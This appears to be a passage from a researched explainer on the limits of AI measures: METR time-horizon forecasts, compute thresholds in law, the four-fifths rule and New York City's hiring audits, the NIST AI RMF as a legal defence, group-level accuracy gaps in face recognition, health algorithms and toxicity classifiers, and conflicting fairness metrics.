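A forecast depends heavily on the slope of the trend. Going from 4 hours 49 minutes to 167 hours takes 5.1 doublings. That is 36 months at seven months per doubling, or 20 months at four, the pace Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart. With a four-month doubling time, starting from the low end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval gives 26 months, and starting from the high end gives 12. These figures all assume a constant doubling time. Kwa notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing a single parameter for how doublings speed up can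 move the arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

Equal ratios on METR's scale may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

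Data from real work suggest how far off a forecast based on the chart can be. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success on the company's own research tasks rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13 to 35 per cent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. A logistic curve through the two October figures puts the 50 per cent horizon at a little over two hours and the 80 per cent horizon at about a quarter of an hour. A curve fitted to two points is weak evidence, but it suggests that the horizon can be much shorter when the user needs more reliable work.

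Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data with METR-style time horizons that he extrapolated from a broader index of AI ability. His estimate for the best model on September 1 was 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work. This gap is evidence against the extrapolation more than against METR's measurements, which METR calls unreliable above 16 hours. Impossible tasks may also account for part of the gap. If a tenth of the tasks in a company's records were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed at only 90 per cent.

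Kwa defends the measure for a narrower purpose than many people use it for. He argues that the tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so moderate errors in timing them hardly change the long-run doubling time. He concedes that most of the longer tasks lack times from people who did them, so METR could be wrong about how much progress accelerated in 2025. Witkin rejects even the narrower claim. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the sample of people who supplied the human times is small and biased, and he thinks it is hard to say what we can learn from the benchmark at all.

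METR has tried to keep up by adding harder tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. A month later, METR (2026) called the new suite "nearly saturated". In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported on longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to score philosophical arguments. The models did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. The new tasks partly address the complaint about realism, but longer tasks are more expensive to time, and some of their lengths are estimates.

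OpenAI thinks the law should require AI companies to report indicators of how much AI speeds up its own development. Legislators would have to choose the indicator carefully, because forecasts from benchmarks and a company's own records can differ a hundredfold.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common approximation for language models is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

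Researchers took an interest in this number because it helps them plan. Within one family of models, prediction error falls predictably as developers add compute and data, so a developer can estimate how well a large model will predict text before paying to train it. The relationship doesn't cover how much harm the model could do.

Legislators now use compute to decide which models need closer attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The model with 200 billion parameters would be above the EU's threshold and well below California's.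 METR has published a guide for laboratory staff that covers SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315.

The weakness of training compute as a proxy became clear in 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, even though GPT-5 did better on most tests of reasoning and programming. OpenAI had put more of its effort into training after the first, most expensive stage. A legal threshold set between the two models' compute levels would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

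Thresholds also go out of date. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, an ability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute would take an eighth as much, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is far below California's threshold, but the ability would be no less dangerous. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses while it answers, which developers can increase to get better results from the same model.

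In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler make probably the best case for using training compute anyway. They want regulators to use it as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and to base decisions about safeguards on that examination. Compute is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training starts, and reducing it usually makes a model worse. Tests of dangerous abilities have few of these advantages, because they require a finished model and experts to examine it.

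Suppose developers release 500 models in a year and 20 of them could do serious harm. A compute threshold selects 40, including 16 of the 20. If the regulator examines only those 40, it avoids 460 examinations but misses four dangerous models. If it instead uses the threshold alone to decide which models are dangerous, it restricts 24 harmless models and declares four dangerous ones safe. Whether missing four is acceptable depends on what those models can do, which the threshold doesn't measure.

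Under the EU's law, a developer can argue that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing one. California requires a state department to recommend changes to its definitions each year. Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for such thresholds to work. Her objection is strongest against a fixed number that legislators rarely revisit. It is weaker where a regulator has the power to add models below the threshold and the staff to find them.

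### The four-fifths rule and New York City's hiring audits

In 1978, four US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to examine more closely. If an employer hires one sex or racial group at less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that its hiring procedure puts the group at a substantial disadvantage. An employer that hires 30 per cent of male applicants and 21 per cent of female applicants has a ratio of 0.7, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

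The guidelines don't treat the ratio as decisive. Smaller gaps can still count and larger ones may not, mainly because of sample size. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is only 0.6, but if every applicant had a 40 per cent chance of being hired, a gap of two or more would occur about half the time. If a large company hires 10,000 of 100,000 men and 8,100 of 100,000 women, the ratio is 0.81 and the company passes, although the gap is about fifteen times its standard error, too large for chance to plausibly explain.

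Computer scientists later turned the ratio into an automated test. Fairness toolkits such as AIF360 calculate it under the name "disparate impact", which is also the legal term for a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. Watkins, McKenna and Chen object to equating the two in *The Four-Fifths Rule is Not Disparate Impact* (2022). In a US court, showing an unequal result is only the first step. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, and the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. A program that only compares hiring rates cannot assess the employer's justification or the available alternatives.

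The software version can also pass a tool that an official would want to examine. Suppose a screening program rejects 1 in 100 men and 20 in 100 women. The selection rates are 99 and 80 per cent, so the ratio is 0.81 and the program passes, even though women are twenty times as likely to be rejected.

New York City's Local Law 144 took the same calculation further from its original use. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and to publish a summary. Because the law sets no threshold, many readers will probably apply the four-fifths cut-off themselves. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the workshop reported by the National Academies that the law was the first in the country to require such audits. She said that when campaigners asked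 why the audits left out disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. A disabled applicant who sees a published bias audit may wrongly assume that it covers disability.

Few employers seem to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that weigh heavily in a decision, and employers judge whether theirs do. An applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

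The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors did not establish that each company had broken the law, but the difference suggests that the city's count was a poor measure of compliance.

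A very low ratio is a good reason to investigate further, and defenders of the ratio can argue that it was always meant to be crude. An employer needs only four numbers to calculate it, and anyone can check the result. Local Law 144 at least made some of those numbers visible to applicants and journalists. But these strengths don't justify a developer advertising a tool as free of bias because it scored 0.81, or a city requiring the ratio without checking who publishes it.

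The ratio's original use has become less secure since April 2025, when an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. Developers may keep using the ratio as a fairness test after the officials who devised it have largely stopped acting on it.

### The AI RMF as a legal defence

NIST wrote the AI RMF as voluntary advice on managing risk and states that its recommended actions are not a checklist. Two state legislatures still made it part of a legal defence. Here people rely on compliance with the framework, or with a document based on it, rather than on a score, as a sign that a company took reasonable care.

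The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids, among other things, developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. A company can defend itself if it discovered the violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Feedback and adversarial testing can also support the defence.

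Colorado's 2024 act on discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending offered a similar defence. A company could use it if it found and corrected its violation and otherwise complied with the latest version of the AI RMF, an international standard or an equivalent framework. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 30, 2026, to give itself time to reconsider the act. A company that had planned around the 2024 text could no longer be sure that the defence would survive.

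The main difficulty is that each organisation using the AI RMF sets its own measures and limits, so there is no common threshold for compliance. Suppose one company accepts a chatbot that gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of dangerous requests, while another allows no more than 0.1 per cent. If both document their reasons, test their systems and act on the results, both might claim to comply, although the first accepts a rate twenty times as high. A court would have to decide what compliance means using a document that NIST didn't write for that purpose.

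State laws that refer to the "latest" or "most recent" version also let a federal revision change the legal defence they offer without a vote in the state. If NIST removed its passages on unequal effects, a company might comply with the new text without having examined the harm that Colorado wrote its act to prevent. A reference to a fixed version would avoid this, but the advice would gradually go out of date.

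Supporters can reply that legislators have to refer to something, and that a legislature is badly placed to write and update technical advice. They can also cite a precedent in data security. Since 2018, Ohio has offered companies a defence against some data breach lawsuits if their security programmes follow NIST's cybersecurity framework or certain other standards.

The best argument for these defences is that they reward companies for looking for their own mistakes. Without such a defence, a company's lawyers might advise against a test whose results could later appear in court. Both states require more than a written policy. The company must also have found the violation, and Colorado's 2024 text required the company to fix it. Meeting these conditions is some evidence that the company took care, but much weaker evidence that the system was safe, so a buyer should not treat a seller's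 legal defence as a risk assessment.

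## Measures that are less accurate for some groups

A measure can serve its original purpose and still mislead about some of the people it covers, in three ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose a town tests its tap water for lead. Homes in the north have old pipes, so people there drink more lead than people in the south. The town publishes only the average for all homes, which hides the difference. The north also has hard water, which makes the test kit read too low.

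The pipes harm one group more, the average hides that harm, and the kit measures it less accurately for that group. The town needs new pipes, separate results for each district and a better kit. If it publishes separate results but keeps the old kit, people in the north may see a reassuring figure and stop asking about the pipes.

### What an average hides

Suppose an AI system is 98 per cent accurate for a group that makes up 90 per cent of its cases, and 70 per cent accurate for a group that makes up the other 10 per cent. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70, or 95.2 per cent. The smaller group has fifteen times the error rate of the larger one and accounts for almost two thirds of all the errors. In a school where half the pupils belong to the smaller group, the same system would be 84 per cent accurate.

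The average can also lead a developer to focus on the larger group. Raising accuracy by one point for that group adds 0.9 points to the overall score, as much as raising it by nine points for the smaller group.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female, and showed how far average accuracy can differ from accuracy for particular groups. People with lighter skin made up about 80 per cent of one existing test set and about 86 per cent of another, so the researchers built their own from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They labelled each person's skin type on a six-point scale used by dermatologists, then combined the three lighter types into one group and the three darker types into another.

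| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Separate results for men and women would have shown only part of this. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7 per cent for all women and 12.9 per cent for all darker-skinned people, but about 21 per cent for darker-skinned women. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on any other group, so skin colour alone can't explain its errors.

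Some of the African portraits were of lower quality, which could have caused the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistently good and showed people with a wide range of skin types. The pattern was much the same, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. The researchers did not conclude that dark skin itself caused the errors, because it may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the programs' training data.

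### Face recognition at a fixed threshold

*Gender Shades* tested programs that guess someone's sex from a single photograph. People often cited it as evidence against face recognition, which it did not test. Face recognition software compares two photographs, gives them a similarity score and treats them as the same person if the score reaches a threshold. A *false positive* is a match between photographs of two different people, and a *false negative* is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

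Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, measured false positives and false negatives for NIST. They ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from US police, visa, immigration and border records. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. On good photographs, most algorithms had the most false positives for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and the fewest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests the gap depends on how developers build and train an algorithm.

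The two errors also have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false negatives depend strongly on photography. A badly lit picture of a dark-skinned person can cause one, as can a camera not adjusted for a very tall traveller. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, when an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than to pairs from another.

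Grother and colleagues criticise a common way of reporting these errors that can completely hide such a difference. Suppose that at one threshold, an algorithm wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers from group A and 1 in 100 from group B. To compare false negatives fairly, a researcher might raise the threshold for group B until its false positive rate is also 1 in 10,000, and the published table would then show no difference in false positives. But a real system normally uses one threshold for everyone, so the hundredfold difference would remain at an airport or a police station.

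The industry reasonably objects to quoting only ratios. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1 per cent for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. Both rates are low, and the difference may hardly matter for unlocking a phone.

A difference in false match rates matters more when police search a database. If each comparison is independent, searching 1,000 other people from the same group produces at least one false match 63 per cent of the time when the false match rate is 0.1 per cent, and about 10 per cent of the time when it is 0.01 per cent. Not every search algorithm compares faces separately, so NIST tests searches directly. In a search of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, it found more false positives for African American women, though not with every algorithm. The algorithms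 that treated groups most equally were also among the most accurate, according to *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019). A buyer may therefore not have to give up accuracy to get more equal results.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some newer algorithms still show large differences between groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an example in which searches for East Asian women produced false positives about 200 times as often as searches for East European women. In NIST's examples, the ratio for West African women was about 19. Another algorithm's rates stayed within a factor of three.

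These ratios depend partly on who is in the database. NIST's database held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women, so an East Asian woman had more chances to be mistaken for someone else. If false positives rise in proportion to the number of people from the same group, the ratio of 200 would fall to about 60 in a database with equal numbers from each group, and the ratio of 19 would rise to about 50. This rough correction suggests that much of the apparent difference between East Asian and West African women came from the database. NIST warns against applying the figures to other databases.

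One-to-one comparisons avoid this complication. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) reported how often one algorithm, at a single threshold, wrongly matched pairs of men aged 20 to 35. The rate ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on region of birth. The threshold's nominal rate was about 1 in 33,000, so a border agency that relied on it would underestimate the highest rate by a factor of about 21.

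British results also show that a single figure for a broad group can hide large differences within it. In December 2025 the Home Office published a test by the National Physical Laboratory of a program that police used to search custody photographs. The false positive rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 9.9 per cent for women and 0.4 per cent for men. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in tests. The strength of that evidence depends on how many people were in each group, because a test with few people can fail to detect even a large difference.

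Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that differences between groups were falling among the newest programs that estimate age from a face. The size of the improvement depends on how one summarises the differences. NIST uses several summaries, including the ratio of the highest error rate to the lowest and the ratio of the highest to the geometric mean. Four groups with error rates of 1, 10, 10 and 100 per million and four with rates of 1, 1, 1 and 100 have the same ratio of highest to lowest. On the second summary, the first set scores 10 and the other about 32, because one group in the second set has 100 times the error rate of each of the others.

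### Health-care costs and health need

In face recognition, testers know whether two photographs show the same person. When nobody can observe the true answer directly, testers check against a substitute, which may itself be less accurate for one group. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in software that American hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care.

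The failure happened in these steps:

1. Hospitals wanted to give extra nursing and appointments to the patients with the greatest health needs.
2. Health need is hard to observe, so the developer trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year.
3. Black patients cost less than white patients who were equally ill, for reasons that included poorer access to care. With the same number of chronic conditions, they cost about $1,800 a year less.
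4. The algorithm learned this pattern and gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients, even though its inputs did not include race.
5. Hospitals used the scores to choose patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify.

In a simplified example, each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A predicted cost of $8,000 then means four conditions for the white patient and five for the Black patient. The real gap was about this size. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26 per cent. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the gap would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

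Separate accuracy figures for Black and white patients would not have revealed the problem if the developer had compared predictions only with costs. Patients with the same score had about the same costs whatever their race, so the algorithm worked by that standard. The researchers found the problem because they also had diagnoses and laboratory test results.

They then trained a new version to predict the number of active chronic conditions instead of cost, and the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. They also worked with the developer to test a target that combined health and cost, using data from about 3.7 million patients. With the original target, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The combined target reduced this excess by 84 per cent.

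A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. People who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, so the count could understate the needs of the same patients as cost did. Cost is arguably the right target for an insurer that only wants to forecast its spending. The score was valid for that purpose, and the mistake was to read it as a measure of need. Nobody had gamed the score, and more data on costs would not have corrected the mistake.

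### Measurement invariance

The cost score fails measurement invariance, just as a filter that misreads a dialect does. To state the condition formally, let *X* be the score, θ the true value of whatever the score should measure, and *G* the group. A measure is invariant, in the sense of expected scores, if

E[*X* | θ, *G* = *g*] = E[*X* | θ] for every θ and every group *g*.

Among people with the same true value, knowing someone's group should not help predict their score. The condition allows groups to have different average scores. If the water in the north really contains more lead, an accurate kit will give higher readings there. A stricter version requires the whole distribution of scores at each true value to be the same across groups, which also rules out a kit whose readings are correct on average but more erratic in the north.

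Psychologists look at individual questions to find out where a test breaks the condition. Suppose a mathematics test includes a problem about batting averages, and some of the pupils have never seen a baseball game. Those pupils may get the problem wrong more often simply because they are weaker at mathematics, so the tester compares pupils with similar total scores.

| Total score | Pupils who know baseball | Pupils who don't |
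|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 right, 60 wrong | 20 right, 80 wrong |
| High | 80 right, 20 wrong | 60 right, 40 wrong |

In the low band, the odds of a right answer are 40 to 60 for pupils who know baseball and 20 to 80 for the others, a ratio of 2.67. The ratio in the high band is also 2.67, so the Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard way of combining such ratios across bands, gives 2.67 overall. A fair question should give about 1. Psychologists call this discrepancy *differential item functioning*. It gives the tester a reason to examine the question, which may depend on knowledge of baseball.

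The method can miss an error that affects the whole test, because the total score comes from the same test. If every question were about baseball, the total would be too low for the same pupils, and comparing pupils with equal totals would remove most of the difference the tester was looking for. Finding such an error requires evidence from outside the test, like the laboratory results for the cost score.

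### Dialect and toxicity scores

Many developers use automatic classifiers to score how offensive or "toxic" a text is when they moderate websites and test chatbots. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that such classifiers often rate text in African American English as more offensive than it is, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. For example, Google's Perspective tool gave "I saw him yesterday" a very low toxicity score and "I saw his ass yesterday" a very high one, although the two can mean the same in African American English. The researchers also trained classifiers on widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled for offensiveness, and one classifier marked almost half the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive. The labels were part of the cause. People were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive when the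 researchers told them a tweet's probable dialect or its author's likely race.

A classifier trained on such labels can do well when a developer tests it on more of them, because the test labels contain the same error. As with health costs, the problem is that the developer treats a flawed measure as the truth. Branford and Kraft describe how this can carry over to current models. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that prompts language models and scores what they write, uses Perspective for the scoring. The benchmark has become a standard test of toxicity and part of larger evaluation suites, despite research on Perspective's biases, including a 2026 study. A developer who trains a chatbot to score well on such a benchmark could end up with one that avoids the dialect but is no less hostile to the people who speak it.

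One serious objection is that many readers do find such words offensive, so the classifier correctly predicts their reaction. Measurement invariance assumes agreement on the true value, and here that depends on what the classifier is meant to measure. It may be accurate if the target is "what an average American reader dislikes", but if the target is hostility towards the person addressed, people who speak the dialect are better judges of messages written in it. A developer has to state which target they chose before anyone can test the classifier for invariance.

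### Safety tests in other languages

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) warned NIST not to assume that safety results in English would hold in other languages. Most benchmarks were in English, and many of the others did not reflect how native speakers write or what they know. For example, OpenAI supported its claims about GPT-4's performance in other languages with machine translations of an English test. CDT also cited research in which people bypassed English-language safeguards by writing requests in another language. Anyone with translation software can exploit a weakness in one language, so it can also affect people who don't speak that language.

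In 2025, AI safety institutes and other government bodies from several countries tested two models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. Their joint study, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that the strength of safeguards varied by language and type of harm, as did the reliability of the language models that graded the answers. People also reviewed answers in each language, so the researchers could distinguish differences in the tested models' safeguards from errors in the automated grading.

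Without such a review, even the direction of the error is hard to guess. Let *d* be the share of harmful answers that a grader detects, *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, and *o* the share of all answers that it flags. The true rate of harmful answers is (*o* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*). Suppose a grader flags 5 per cent of a chatbot's answers in both English and Telugu. If it detects 90 per cent of harmful answers in English and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, the true rate in English is 4.5 per cent. If it detects 60 per cent and wrongly flags 4 per cent in Telugu, the true rate there is 1.8 per cent. The chatbot is then safer in Telugu, even though the grader is less accurate there. If the grader wrongly flagged fewer harmless answers in Telugu, the true rate there could instead be higher than in English.

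Translation can also make a test less accurate. A literal translation of an English threat may sound absurd in Korean, and a chatbot that ignores it may still respond to a threat worded as a Korean speaker would write it. The English and Korean versions then test different things, even though their sentences match.

### Small groups and uncertain labels

The obvious remedy for a misleading average is disaggregated evaluation, or reporting results for each group as well as overall. At the workshop reported by the National Academies, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said this approach can make systems fairer even when the tests are automated. But it requires much more data than an overall score does.

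The 95 per cent margin of error for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* cases is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 50 cases and 90 per cent accuracy, the margin is about 8 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 860 cases. The margin for the difference between two such groups of 50 is larger, at about 12 points.

Samples shrink quickly when an evaluator divides people by several characteristics at once. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so a test with 2,000 cases has only 50 for each on average, and far fewer for the rarest. An evaluator who checks many groups will also find differences due to chance. If a system treats 20 groups equally and the evaluator tests each one at the usual 5 per cent level, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will wrongly appear to be treated differently.

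The best solution is usually to deliberately collect more cases from small groups. One of the older test sets that Buolamwini and Gebru examined had about 22 darker-skinned women among its 500 people, while their own test set had about 270 darker-skinned women. An error rate of 34.7 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points with 22 people and less than 6 with 270. Their South African subset still had only about 27 lighter-skinned women. Microsoft's program made no mistakes on them, but a program with a true error rate of 10 per cent would also have made none about 6 per cent of the time.

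Evaluators can also use statistical models that estimate a small group's result partly from the results of similar groups. This reduces the margin of error, but it pulls the estimate towards the other groups' results and can hide an unusual problem in the small group.

Testers often don't know which group each person belongs to. NIST has no detailed records of ethnicity for its face recognition tests, so it uses country of birth instead. It leaves out countries such as France, the United Kingdom and the United States, where high migration makes country of birth a poor guide to ethnicity. It combines neighbouring countries to get larger samples, but it doesn't combine whole continents, because people within a continent look too different from one another. These choices are sensible, but they leave a British police force without a direct estimate of accuracy for Black people born in Britain.

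Wrong group labels tend to make gaps in accuracy between groups look smaller. Suppose two equally large groups have accuracies of 98 and 70 per cent, and an evaluator assigns one person in five to the wrong group at random. The measured accuracies would be 92.4 and 75.6 per cent, so a gap of 28 points would appear to be about 17.

The categories may also be open to dispute. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type over race because people of the same race can have very different skin tones, and racial categories vary between countries and over time. They acknowledge that their scale is skewed towards lighter skin, and that the programs' two sex labels don't cover everyone. Race may still be the better category for studying discrimination by employers, who may treat two applicants alike because they see both as Black, even if their skin tones differ.

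Evaluators with limited money have to decide which groups to study first. CDT warns that setting priorities mainly by how many people a harm affects leads to too little work on harms to already marginalised communities. A rare but severe error for a small group can deserve attention before a mild error for everybody, though the small group will also be more expensive to measure.

### People who are harmed but are not users

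Companies often measure harm with data they already have, such as users' complaints, ratings and logs. This data can leave out non-users entirely, though NIST wants measures of harm to take them into account.

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition on people in its shops, and the US Federal Trade Commission reported that the system generated thousands of false positive matches. NIST uses the case to illustrate the effects of false positives outside the laboratory. The users were the shops' employees, and the people at risk were customers whom the system mistook for somebody else. Employees might have rated the system highly because it was fast and easy to use, while a customer they asked to leave might not have known that software was involved, and so could not have reported the error.

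User data can also miss harm to people who have stopped using a system. Suppose the system that is 98 per cent accurate for nine tenths of its users and 70 per cent accurate for the rest is a telephone service that misunderstands a regional accent. If many callers with that accent give up, and their share of calls falls from 10 to 2 per cent, overall accuracy rises from 95.2 to 97.4 per cent, although the service has not improved for anyone. To notice this, the company would have to compare its callers with the people it is supposed to serve, and ask some of those who stopped calling why they did.

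## Fairness metrics and why they conflict

A developer who has separate results for each group still has to decide which results should be equal across groups. Researchers have written many formulas for this, known as fairness metrics. These metrics are also proxies, so they can leave out part of what people mean by fairness, and a developer can train a system to satisfy one without making it fairer. A good result on one metric therefore doesn't prove that a system is fair, though a seller may present it as proof. Fairness metrics can also conflict, so that a system can meet one only by failing another.

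### What could be equal

Suppose a court uses a program that flags some defendants as likely to reoffend. Let *D* = 1 if the program flags a defendant and *Y* = 1 if the defendant later reoffends, and let *G* be the defendant's group, *a* or *b*.

*Demographic parity* means that the program flags the same share of each group:

P(*D* = 1 | *G* = *a*) = P(*D* = 1 | *G* = *b*)

Demographic parity takes no account of who reoffends. The four-fifths rule tests a looser version of it in hiring. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers demographic parity suitable for allocating jobs or university places but hard to justify for predicting crime.

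*Equal error rates* means that the program makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both groups. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people flagged among those who will not reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people not flagged among those who will.

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *a*) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *b*)

P(*D* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *a*) = P(*D* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *b*)

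This is measurement invariance for a yes-or-no flag, with later reoffending as the true value.

*Equal predictive value* means that the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who reoffend, is the same in both groups.

P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G* = *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G* = *b*)

A defendant who will not reoffend has the most reason to care about the false positive rate. Predictive value is more useful to a judge, who sees only the flag and doesn't know who will reoffend. If the program gives a score instead of a flag, the condition that corresponds to equal predictive value is *calibration*, which means that among people with the same score, the same share reoffends in every group.

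### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that these quantities are tied together by the base rate, the share of a group that really reoffends. Call it *p*, and suppose the group has *N* people. Then *pN* people will reoffend, and the program correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not reoffend gives

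FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The table applies this to two groups of 10,000 people. In both, the PPV is 80 per cent and the FNR is 30 per cent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People who will reoffend | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Correct flags | 3,500 | 1,400 |
| Wrong flags | 875 | 350 |
| People who will not reoffend | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

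A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who won't reoffend, it flags four times as large a share in group A as in group B. Overall, it flags about 44 per cent of group A and 17.5 per cent of group B, so it also fails demographic parity.

Removing the gap in false positive rates creates a different gap between the groups. If the PPV stays at 80 per cent, the program can lower group A's false positive rate to 4.4 per cent only by missing 82.5 per cent of that group's reoffenders. If the program instead has group A's original error rates in both groups, it makes 1,400 correct flags and 1,400 wrong ones in group B, so a flag is right 50 per cent of the time in group B, compared with 80 per cent in group A.

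So when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a program generally can't have both equal predictive values and equal error rates across groups. The one exception under the identity is a program that misses some reoffenders but never flags anyone wrongly, because its false positive rate is zero in every group.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores that has no such exception. It considers three conditions: the scores are calibrated, people who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who won't. These conditions can rarely all hold. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*. Let *y* be the average score of people who will reoffend and *x* the average score of people who won't. Then *p* = *py* + (1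 − *p*)*x* in both groups. If the base rates differ, this is possible only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that risk scores can come close to meeting all the conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so a judge who estimates risk without a computer faces the same conflict.

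### The COMPAS dispute

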